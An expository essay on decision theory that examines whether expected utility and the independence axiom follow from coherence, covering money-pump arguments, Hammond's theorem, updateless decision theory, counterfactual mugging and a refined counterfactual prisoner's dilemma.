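# Coherence, Updatelessness and Expected Utility: Does Every Decision Theory Need a Coherence Principle?

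## Preferences, updating and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and wants should choose. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a single person. When the agent does not know what a choice will lead to, the standard rule, called expected utility theory, is to take the option whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, it is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality (choosing good means to whatever ends one has), although it faces challenges from infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

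Its defenders usually appeal to coherence, the requirement that decisions made in different situations fit together. If they don't, the defenders argue, a series of offers can lead the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In 2022, on the forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant objected that this defence assumes agents stop caring about possibilities their observations have ruled out. Vladimir Nesov replied that without that assumption, an agent has no concept of coherence.

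### Lotteries and expected utility

An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. The definition comes from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of expected utility theory, and the word "everything" matters: if a traveller would resent having missed a better trip, the resentment belongs in the outcome. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome, and a lottery can have other lotteries among its prizes. *Utilities* are numbers assigned to outcomes, higher for better ones, and the *expected utility* of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. For a lottery L that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on:

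EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Utilities can be derived from preferences over lotteries, as a holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can't tell from this ranking alone whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery's expected utility is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾, so Bangkok's utility must also be ¾.

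She can use that number to judge new lotteries. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of ½, less than Bangkok's ¾, so she should choose Bangkok. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and the even lottery is 3, so she should still choose Bangkok. Utility in this sense measures preference, and it need not track pleasure, money or self-interest. A person who would rather give to charity than eat a lavish dinner has a higher utility for giving.

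So far we have assumed that the traveller ranks lotteries by their averages. But she might hate gambling as such, or care mostly about the worst thing that could happen.

### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern closed this gap in 1944 by deriving the averages from preferences. They put four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This requirement is stronger than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

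*Transitivity* means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.

*Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

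*Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Write A ≽ B for "the agent likes A at least as much as B", and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Then, for all lotteries A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1:

A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

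Gustafsson distinguishes several versions. This two-way version is the simplest, though the theorem needs only a weaker one. The rationale is that C is equally likely whichever mixture the agent picks, so C cannot be a reason for picking either.

Independence is the axiom most at stake in what follows, and people who seem perfectly sensible violate it. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. Yet she also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may end up with nothing either way and so goes for the larger prize. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing, so by independence her preference should not have flipped. No utilities can fit her preferences either. If getting nothing has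 utility 0, her first preference requires $1 million to be worth more than half as much as $3 million. Her second requires a third of the value of $3 million to exceed two thirds of the value of $1 million, which makes $1 million worth less than half as much.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem generalises this. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The assignment is unique once one has picked a zero and a unit, as with the traveller's two scales. If the agent's preferences break even one axiom, no such assignment exists.

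The theorem establishes what follows from the axioms, but it gives no reason to accept them. It supplies only one of three premises in the argument that people often have in mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* sets out in full. The other two are that the axioms really are requirements of rationality, and that an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility really has the beliefs and utilities in that representation. Both are controversial. The last is questionable because the same preferences can also be represented in other ways, in which the agent has different beliefs and does not maximise expected utility.

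In this dispute, the trouble lies with the first. The woman with the millions can accept every line of the proof and still reject independence, because her preferences seem fine to her. Persuading her requires an argument from outside the theorem.

The theorem also has no notion of time. It assumes that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities, so it makes no difference whether the uncertainty resolves all at once or in steps. Real agents learn things between choices, and the usual arguments for independence rely on this.

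### A coin toss, then a choice

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. Each way that events can go after the toss is a *branch*. On the tails branch, the agent receives a prize Z and has nothing to decide. On the heads branch, the agent sees the result and then chooses between X and Y.

*Updating* means discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and deciding based on those that remain. An updating agent that sees heads drops the tails branch, which raises the probability of heads from ½ to 1. It then compares X with Y and ignores Z.

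A *policy* specifies what to do after each possible observation. This tree has only two policies, "X if heads" and "Y if heads". Before the toss, the first is the lottery ½X + ½Z and the second is the lottery ½Y + ½Z. These match the independence formula with p = ½. An agent whose preferences satisfy independence therefore ranks the two policies before the toss the same way it ranks X and Y after seeing heads.

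An *updateless agent* acts on the policy it judges best without updating on its observations. Wei Dai introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where he pointed out that the agent doesn't need to set the probability of ruled-out possibilities to zero and rescale the rest. In LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent picks the mapping from observations to actions with the highest expected utility, as estimated by the beliefs it held before observing anything. The original updateless agent was therefore an expected utility maximiser too, although Dai called maximising expected utility a temporary placeholder, at least for handling uncertainty about mathematics. The definition used here leaves open how the agent judges policies, since that is in dispute.

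An updateless agent still responds to what it observes. In Dai's example, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent must state a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is ½ at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. An updating agent would state the same numbers. The updateless agent's answers depend on the draws because its policy specifies an answer for each possible sequence of draws, but its ranking of policies does not change.

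Suppose the agent faces a choice on each branch and ranks policies by expected utility. A policy's score is then half the utility of what happens on heads plus half the utility of what happens on tails. If each term depends only on what the agent does on that branch, the best policy combines the best act on heads with the best act on tails. An agent that updates will find both acts, so the two kinds of agent agree in this case.

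This can break when the payoff on one branch depends on what the agent would do on the other. In an example from the LessWrong entry, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation shows that the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Taking $10 on both branches earns $10, taking $20 on both earns $20, and either mixed policy earns nothing. In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chose an act for each observation separately. If such an agent expects its counterpart on the other branch to take $10, it does best by taking $10 too. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose the whole policy at once, so that it always takes $20.

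Alternatively, the agent might value combinations of branches in a way that no weighted sum captures. For example, it might want X on heads because it would have had Z on tails. Only in this second case has the agent given up on expected utility. An agent that refuses to update because its branches affect one another's payoffs can still rank its policies by expected utility.

Two further requirements concern how a choice relates to the rest of the tree. *Separability* requires that a choice depend only on what is still possible from that point on. Much of the literature calls it consequentialism, a name it shares with an unrelated family of moral theories. Gustafsson calls it Decision-Tree Separability and assumes it for most of his book before defending it. In the coin tree, it means that the choice between X and Y must not depend on what Z was, or on whether tails was ever possible. Updating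 agents satisfy separability if they base their choices only on the remaining possibilities, but updateless agents need not satisfy it.

*Dynamic consistency* means carrying out, at each later point, the plan judged best at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates its failure with Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home. He foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island forever, so he has himself tied to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. The only obstacle to his best plan was that he would not have carried it out.

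Neither dynamic consistency nor separability implies the other. An unbound Ulysses who stays with the sirens respects separability, because he chooses among the options still open to him by the wants he then has, but he abandons his plan. Conversely, an agent might decide before the toss to take Y if heads, because of how Y combines with Z, and then take Y on heads even though it would have taken X had there never been a coin. That agent keeps its plan but violates separability. Updateless agents are dynamically consistent almost automatically, because as long as their prior ranking of policies doesn't change, the plan they consult after the toss is the one they started with. The song changed what Ulysses wanted, whereas in the coin tree the agent's wants can stay fixed while only its knowledge changes.

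Beliefs are coherent when they fit a single probability distribution. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain and 50 per cent sure of no rain has incoherent beliefs, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. Coherence of preferences concerns what an agent chooses, or would choose, across different lotteries and at different points of a decision tree, and having coherent probabilities does not settle which preferences are coherent.

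We can require an agent's decisions to fit together, and expected utility is one account of what that means. The usual argument for this account considers choices an agent makes after an observation, once it has discarded the possibilities the observation ruled out. That argument doesn't seem to apply to an agent that does not update. What, if anything, should constrain such an agent instead?

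## The switch and the coin: from coherence to expected utility

At a symposium in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some hypothetical gambles. Savage was presenting his axioms for choice under uncertainty there, which became the standard ones, and his answers violated one of them. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he later changed one answer and wrote that he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his original choices. Many people share those choices. The usual argument for independence, the axiom these choices violate, tries to show that anyone who chooses this way can be led to throw money away.

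### The Allais pattern

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses a simplified version with four gambles:

- 1A: $1 million for certain
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer 1A to 1B because they value the certainty of the million. Most people also prefer 2B to 2A, because 45% doesn't feel very different from 50% and the prize is much larger. Together, these preferences are called the *Allais pattern*. In the experiment Yudkowsky describes, separate groups answer the two questions, but the argument needs a single agent who has both preferences, as Savage did.

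No utilities fit a preference for both 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A, just as none fitted the woman who wanted a sure $1 million but would gamble when she might get nothing either way. If getting nothing has utility 0, preferring 1A to 1B requires $1 million to have more than 90% of the utility of $5 million, and preferring 2B to 2A requires it to have less. An expected utility maximiser may choose 1A if the extra $4 million would add less than a ninth as much utility as the first million, but then it must also choose 2A.

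The pattern violates independence because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with an even chance of nothing mixed in. Half of 90% is 45%, so 2B is ½(1B) + ½(nothing), and 2A is ½(1A) + ½(nothing).

Someone might defend the pattern by saying that certainty is valuable in itself. Yudkowsky grants that certainty helps people make plans, but his agent has only a minute before the gamble, which leaves no time for planning. He also grants that people can value the feeling of being certain, but doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a chance at another $4 million. If the feeling does matter that much, we can include it in the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is then a worse outcome than getting nothing after a long shot, and the two preferences no longer conflict with independence. They still conflict with it if the agent cares only about the money.

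### Two pennies

Yudkowsky gives this agent a switch with two settings, A and B. It starts at A. In one minute, someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.

Before the toss, leaving the switch at A means holding gamble 2A, and moving it to B means holding 2B. The agent prefers 2B, and a lot of money is at stake, so it pays a penny to move the switch. The coin then lands tails. The agent now has a 90% chance of $5 million, but it would rather have a certain $1 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

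| When | Options as the agent sees them | Preference behind the payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 2A or 2B | 2B over 2A | One penny to move the switch from A to B |
| After tails | 1A or 1B | 1A over 1B | One penny to move the switch from B to A |

The switch is back where it started and the agent is two cents poorer. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have got nothing and lost one cent. The agent has followed a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here leaving the switch alone, does better whatever happens.

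The loss requires both preferences. An agent that prefers 1B and 2B pays one penny and keeps what it paid for, and an agent that prefers 1A and 2A never pays.

Yudkowsky presents the example as a glimpse of the general idea and says that nothing in the essay is a proof. He thinks the real argument is a theorem by Abraham Wald, which he says he doesn't know how to demonstrate simply. Even so, he concludes that any agent we can't view as maximising expected utility is using a dominated strategy. The switch example alone can't establish that, so we need a more general argument.

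### Hammond's premises

The economist Peter Hammond gave one in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). He uses decision trees, which have points where the agent chooses, points where the outcome is random with known probabilities, and sometimes points where the agent learns an uncertain fact with no assigned probability. A *decision rule* specifies one or more acceptable options at every choice point of every tree.

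Vasco Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language list of the premises, also under the title *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, and Grilo quotes Hammond as calling it very good. There are five premises:

1. *Consequentialism.* Only outcomes matter. If two trees make the same outcomes achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same outcomes in both, however differently the trees are shaped.
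2. *Consistency.* What the agent does at a choice point doesn't depend on how it got there. If we cut off the part of the tree that still lies ahead and treat it as a separate problem, the rule must recommend the same options as before.
3. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule applies to every finite tree that one can build from the outcomes.
4. *Continuity.* A small change in the odds can't make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable.
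5. *State-independence.* If an uncertain fact has no bearing on what the agent receives, it has no bearing on the agent's choice.

Premises 1 to 3 hold if and only if the agent acts on preferences that are complete and transitive and that satisfy independence and a related condition for uncertain facts. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Adding state-independence gives expected utility with probabilities that we can determine from the agent's choices, provided that the same outcomes are available whatever the facts are and that at least three of them differ in rank.

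Completeness here requires only that the rule always accept something, because such a rule settles every comparison. An agent that picks arbitrarily between two options it can't compare looks the same as one that is indifferent between them, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent must be able to rank every pair when it deliberates.

Hammond's labels are confusing because later writers use them differently. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, states his result as "dynamic consistency plus consequentialism implies independence". There, as in much of the literature, "consequentialism" means separability, but in Hammond's argument the *consistency* premise requires separability. His *consequentialism* premise links plans to actions. It requires an agent to end up with the same outcomes whether it chooses a whole plan outright or chooses step by step as the tree unfolds,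 because the same outcomes are achievable either way.

The philosopher Edward McClennen treats the two requirements, dynamic consistency and separability, as separate conditions. In *Consequentialist constructions*, a chapter of his 1990 book on dynamic choice, he argues that Hammond's framework closely matches one defined by four conditions, including these two. We can then ask what happens to an agent that keeps one and gives up the other.

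### From separability and dynamic consistency to independence

For any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, we can build a tree in which, with probability p, the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise receives C. Suppose the agent reaches the choice.

1. *Separability.* C is no longer possible, so the agent must choose as if A and B were all that anyone had ever offered it. Taking A is therefore acceptable if and only if A ≽ B.
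2. *Dynamic consistency.* The agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start. So taking A is acceptable if and only if, at the start, the plan to take A was at least as good as the plan to take B.
3. *Indifference to the tree's shape.* At the start, the plan to take A gives the lottery pA + (1 − p)C, and the plan to take B gives pB + (1 − p)C. The agent must rank the plans as it would rank those two lotteries if it could simply pick one.

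Putting these together:

A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

This is the independence axiom. The domain is unrestricted, so we can build the tree for any A, B, C and p, and the axiom holds for all of them.

The argument requires p to be greater than 0. If p could be 0, both plans would give C for certain, and the agent would have to be indifferent between them. The three steps would then make it indifferent between A and B, whatever they were. Hammond (2022) notes in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* that his 1988 theory likewise needed positive probabilities to avoid the trivial implication that no consequences are regrettable.

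The agent with the switch goes wrong because it can't both satisfy separability and follow the plan it judged best before the toss. That plan was to play 1B, but after tails separability requires 1A, because the agent would choose 1A if there had been no coin. In Yudkowsky's story, it satisfies separability and drops the plan.

### An agent that looks ahead

Yudkowsky's agent doesn't hear about the second offer until it has paid for the first. This weakens the example, because a seller who knows more than the buyer can take money even from sensible people. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance.

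An agent that knows what is coming can use *backward induction*, predicting what it would do at the last choice and using that prediction to make the choice before it. The agent with the switch would predict that, after tails, it will pay to move the switch back to A. Paying to move it to B would therefore waste a penny, so the agent leaves the switch alone and loses nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* claims that such agents are immune to money pumps, and this is true for Yudkowsky's switch.

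But Gustafsson has a pump that works because the agent looks ahead, and we can run it with Yudkowsky's gambles. This time the switch starts at B, so the agent already holds 2B, the gamble it prefers. Before the toss, the seller explains the whole arrangement. For a penny, the seller will lock the switch at B. If the agent declines and the coin lands tails, the seller will offer to move the switch to A for free.

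The agent reasons backwards. After tails it would accept the free move, because it prefers 1A to 1B. So declining the lock amounts to holding 2A, and buying it amounts to holding 2B minus a penny. The agent prefers 2B by much more than a penny, so it pays to stop itself from making the move. Yet it could have had 2B for nothing by declining both the lock and the free move. However the coin lands, it ends up a penny worse off than if it had followed that plan.

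The pump works on any agent that prefers A to B but prefers pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C. Gustafsson assumes that such an agent would pay some small amount to get what it prefers, that it uses backward induction, and that rational preferences never lead an agent to pay for something it knows it could keep for free. He also assumes separability, which is why the agent predicts it will choose 1A after tails.

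Backward induction is controversial when it asks agents to trust that they will choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids the problem here because the agent has no more choices once it has paid. He only has to assume that it trusts itself at points it could reach by choosing rationally.

The pump works only if the agent's preference flips, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires ruling out an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two mixtures. Gustafsson makes A slightly worse, say by a penny, so that the agent still prefers it to B. The mixture of this worsened A with C is worse than the original mixture of A and C, and therefore worse than the mixture of B and C. The agent's preference now flips, and the pump applies. This step relies on transitivity and on the assumption that making one possible result worse makes the whole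 lottery worse. Gustafsson also needs completeness to rule out agents that can't compare the mixtures, and he defends it with a separate pump.

Allais's original gambles need a different pump. Gustafsson (2020) sets them out in dollars in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
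| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Within each pair, the 89% column is the same. If that column shouldn't matter, both choices are between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. But as Gustafsson points out, we can't tell from these preferences which of those two people would choose if there were no 89% column. So the preferences violate the two-way version of independence, but not, by themselves, the weaker version that the theorem uses. Yudkowsky's simplification avoids this complication because 1A and 1B have no common part.

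*Money-Pump Arguments* uses a package of two gambles to exploit an agent with the original preferences. The agent gets gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the seller will let the agent pay, say, two pennies to swap gamble 3 for gamble 4 on heads, or gamble 2 for gamble 1 on tails. The agent would accept either offer.

The two packages have the same odds. An even chance of gamble 3 or gamble 2 gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does an even chance of gamble 4 or gamble 1. So the agent can see before the toss that it will spend two pennies without changing its overall odds. If the seller offers to cancel the swaps in advance for one penny, the agent will accept, although it could have kept the original package for free by refusing every offer.

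This example is harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky's because the agent knows every offer in advance and predicts its own behaviour correctly, yet still pays and gets nothing in return.

### The fresh evaluation after the toss

In each of these cases, the agent makes or predicts a choice after the coin has landed. Yudkowsky writes that, having "observed the coin and updated on its state", the agent thinks it has a 90% chance of $5 million and would rather have the certain $1 million. Garrabrant objects to this step.

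He doesn't deny that the agent should notice how the coin landed. In this step, the agent learns that the coin landed tails and then compares 1A with 1B as if heads had never been possible. Someone can accept that the agent learns the result but reject this way of comparing the options.

Suppose an agent has the Allais pattern but always judges policies from the point of view it had before the toss. It pays a penny to move Yudkowsky's switch from A to B. The coin lands tails, and the seller offers to move the switch back for another penny. The agent compares the policy of staying at B after tails with the policy of returning to A. Apart from the pennies, these are gambles 2B and 2A. The agent prefers 2B, so it declines the offer, having spent one penny to get the gamble it wanted.

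The other pumps fail too. If the switch starts at B, this agent would refuse the free move to A after tails. It knows this in advance, so it has no reason to pay for a lock. With Allais's original gambles, it sees that making both swaps would cost two pennies and leave its odds unchanged, so it doesn't plan to make both. It might plan to make one of them, but then it gets odds it likes in return for its money. It also never has to pay the seller to cancel offers, because it can refuse them.

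The pump therefore needs both the preference reversal and a fresh evaluation after the toss. Independence is sufficient for avoiding the pump, because an agent that satisfies it gets the same answer before and after the toss. It isn't necessary, since an agent whose preferences reverse can follow its plan to play 1B without evaluating afresh, and so never act on its preference for 1A over 1B.

*On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point about Hammond's result. Separability and dynamic consistency together imply independence, but an agent that keeps its plans can give up separability, violate independence and still be safe. In McClennen's *resolute choice*, for example, an agent settles on the best overall plan and sticks to it. Gustafsson's pumps show that giving up dynamic consistency instead doesn't help.

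How much of the case for independence rests on separability, then? I think the honest answer is nearly all of it.

Without separability, nothing in the derivation connects the agent's preference between A and B to what it does when it reaches that choice in the tree. Separability is also close in content to independence, since both require the agent to disregard C. Someone who cares how A and B combine with C has the same reason to reject both principles.

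Savage's explanation of his change of mind has a similar gap. In a passage that Hammond quotes, Savage imagines a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio, and he realises that he has made an error. The analogy depends on treating the car as settled and judging the radio separately. That seems right for cars and radios, but the two sides disagree about whether we can judge the branches of a coin toss separately.

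Separability is still attractive in its own right. After the coin lands tails, the agent that sticks with B turns down a certain million for a gamble it would have rejected had there been no coin. The prizes and odds are the same in both cases. The only difference is that the coin could have landed heads, in which case the agent would have got nothing regardless of its choice. To defend sticking with B, we need a reason why a possibility that didn't happen should still matter.

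## Counterfactual mugging: why an agent might refuse to update

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov posed a problem he called *counterfactual mugging*, which offers one reason why a possibility that didn't happen might still matter. Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and predicts choices perfectly. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again. Should the agent pay?

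Suppose the agent values money in proportion to the amount. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An agent that updates drops the heads branch, so it refuses. An updateless agent still ranks the policies as it did before the toss, so it pays.

In Yudkowsky's switch example, the agent changes its mind after the toss because its preferences violate independence. In counterfactual mugging, even an ordinary expected utility maximiser changes its mind if it updates, because what it gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails.

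Choosing a policy instead of a single act isn't enough to make an agent pay. An agent that discards the heads branch and then compares "pay if tails" with "refuse if tails" still finds paying $100 worse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations to act as it would ideally have committed to act.

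*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure as the mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses depend on his accuracy, so he states what he really believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she never shows her card, Bob will say ½ and she will lose 25 cents every time. If she shows only low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. But once Alice sees that her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. If she updates on that, she will show it, which lets Bob infer when her card is high.

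### Why an updating agent would rewrite itself

Suppose an agent that updates hears about Omega before the toss and can rewrite its own decision rule. It values paying at $4,950 and knows it will refuse if it keeps its current rule, so it rewrites itself to pay. An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would keep its decision rule when it could replace it. The updating agent isn't reflectively stable, whereas an agent that already judges policies from before the toss has no reason to change its rule. This reasoning is behind Garrabrant's claim that reflectively stable agents are updateless.

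In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein make a similar argument against causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. They imagine an agent that follows this theory and is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Once the copy exists, the agent defects, because its act has no effect on the copy's. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would then cooperate too.

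However, Soares and Fallenstein show that the agent would modify itself to do well only in problems that begin after the rewrite. If someone already has a copy of its original source code and uses that to predict it, the agent regards the prediction as outside its control and sees no point in changing. Nesov's agent is in a similar position, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it no longer wants to become an agent that pays. The stability argument therefore directly supports only a limited kind of updatelessness, in which the agent stops discarding possibilities from the moment it rewrites itself.

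An agent doesn't have to give up expected utility to be stable, either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. The agents it studies maximise expected utility using several versions of updateless decision theory.

Even if an agent would rewrite itself to pay, it doesn't follow that an agent that hasn't done so should pay. One participant in the comments on *In defense of open minded UDT* notes that this kind of inference requires what they call a big assumption, that an act has the same correlations with the rest of the world as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. The assumption would fail if, for example, predictors could recognise agents that had rewritten themselves but often misjudged other agents.

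Many philosophers would object to an earlier step in the argument. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, decision theorists usually accept that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In one of his examples, Stormy can blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. If she does, Donald is better off paying her than being exposed. She knows this, so blackmail is in her interest. Donald would be better off if she knew that he would irrationally refuse. He may wish he were that kind of person, but this doesn't show that paying is a mistake. By the same reasoning, an updating agent may wish it could rewrite itself and still be right to refuse Omega.

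In the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one commenter points out that an agent that uses backward induction refuses to pay Omega without abandoning a plan, because it predicts its refusal and so never plans to pay. Wei Dai replies that this agent would still rewrite itself before the coin toss if it could. Reflective stability therefore requires more than keeping one's plans, and the commenter asks why lacking it should count as a fault. It is a fault if we judge a decision rule by how well its users do overall, but not if we judge each act by what the agent can still bring about.

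### A dilemma in which refusers always lose

In 2026, Chris Leong proposed a variant in which refusing is costly however the coin lands. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* has six steps:

1. Omega, again a perfect predictor, tosses a coin.
2. Omega predicts what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, writes the prediction down and seals it in an envelope.
3. Omega explains the rules to the agent, including how the coin landed.
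4. Omega asks for $1.
5. The agent pays or refuses.
6. Omega opens the envelope. If it predicted a refusal, it does $1 million worth of damage to the agent.

There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | −$1 | −$1 |
| Refuse on both sides | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Pay only on heads | −$1,000,001 | $0 |
| Pay only on tails | $0 | −$1,000,001 |

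An agent that sees heads and treats its choice on tails as settled will refuse to pay. The prediction in the envelope is about its choice on tails, so refusing saves a dollar whatever the prediction is. The agent refuses on tails for the same reason. It therefore loses $1 million however the coin lands, when it could have lost $1.

Leong's dilemma is a stronger case than the mugging. In the mugging, an agent that refuses on tails ends up $100 richer than one that pays, and paying looks better only when we average over both branches. In Leong's dilemma, an agent that refuses on both sides does worse in either branch than one that pays on both, so we can compare them without taking a weighted average or knowing the probability of heads. The only way to do better than losing $1 is to refuse on one side and pay on the other, which loses $1,000,001 if the coin lands on the side where the agent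 pays.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the difference as one between "all-upside" cases, where the agent that makes the choice gets the gains, and "mixed-upside" cases like the mugging, where the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. In Leong's dilemma, the gains go instead to the agent that pays.

But the dilemma is a better argument against refusing to pay than against updating. An agent can update on heads and still reason that it would make the same choice on either side of the coin, since the two sides don't differ in any important way. So if it pays, the envelope almost certainly contains a prediction that it would pay. Some agents use the same reasoning to cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds that updatelessness makes no difference to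 an agent's decision in games of that kind. If Omega asked for a different sum on each side, the link between the choices would be weaker. The agent could no longer assume that they would match, and it might have to compare whole policies.

### Objections to paying

*indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* raised doubts about independence that helped to motivate updateless decision theory. In the comments on that post, one participant says that the agent in counterfactual mugging should keep its $100 because the game is over and paying can't gain it any money in another branch.

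In the reply, history forks, with equal chances of producing agent A or agent B. Suppose each agent can secure either one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. If both look after themselves, the expected gain for each agent's goals, calculated before the fork, is half a unit. If each serves the other, it is one and a half. This is how trade works, except that only one of the traders will ever exist. The calculation is correct, but it is made from the standpoint before the fork, which the objector sees no reason to adopt. An agent that already exists, and cares only about what happens in its own branch, gives up a unit by serving the other and gets nothing back. So the reply won't persuade anyone who thinks the game is over.

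The objection is much weaker against Leong's dilemma. One commenter on *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that nobody can be punished through the self who saw the other side of the coin, because that self doesn't exist. But Omega's prediction about that self is a fact in the agent's actual world. An agent that would refuse on either side should expect Omega to have predicted this, and so expect the damage.

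Another commenter doubts that a perfect predictor is possible, because the agent's strategy might involve predicting Omega, and no general method can predict what every program will do. Leong suggests a time limit, after which Omega treats silence as refusal. The commenter replies that this changes the question to what an imperfect reasoner should do.

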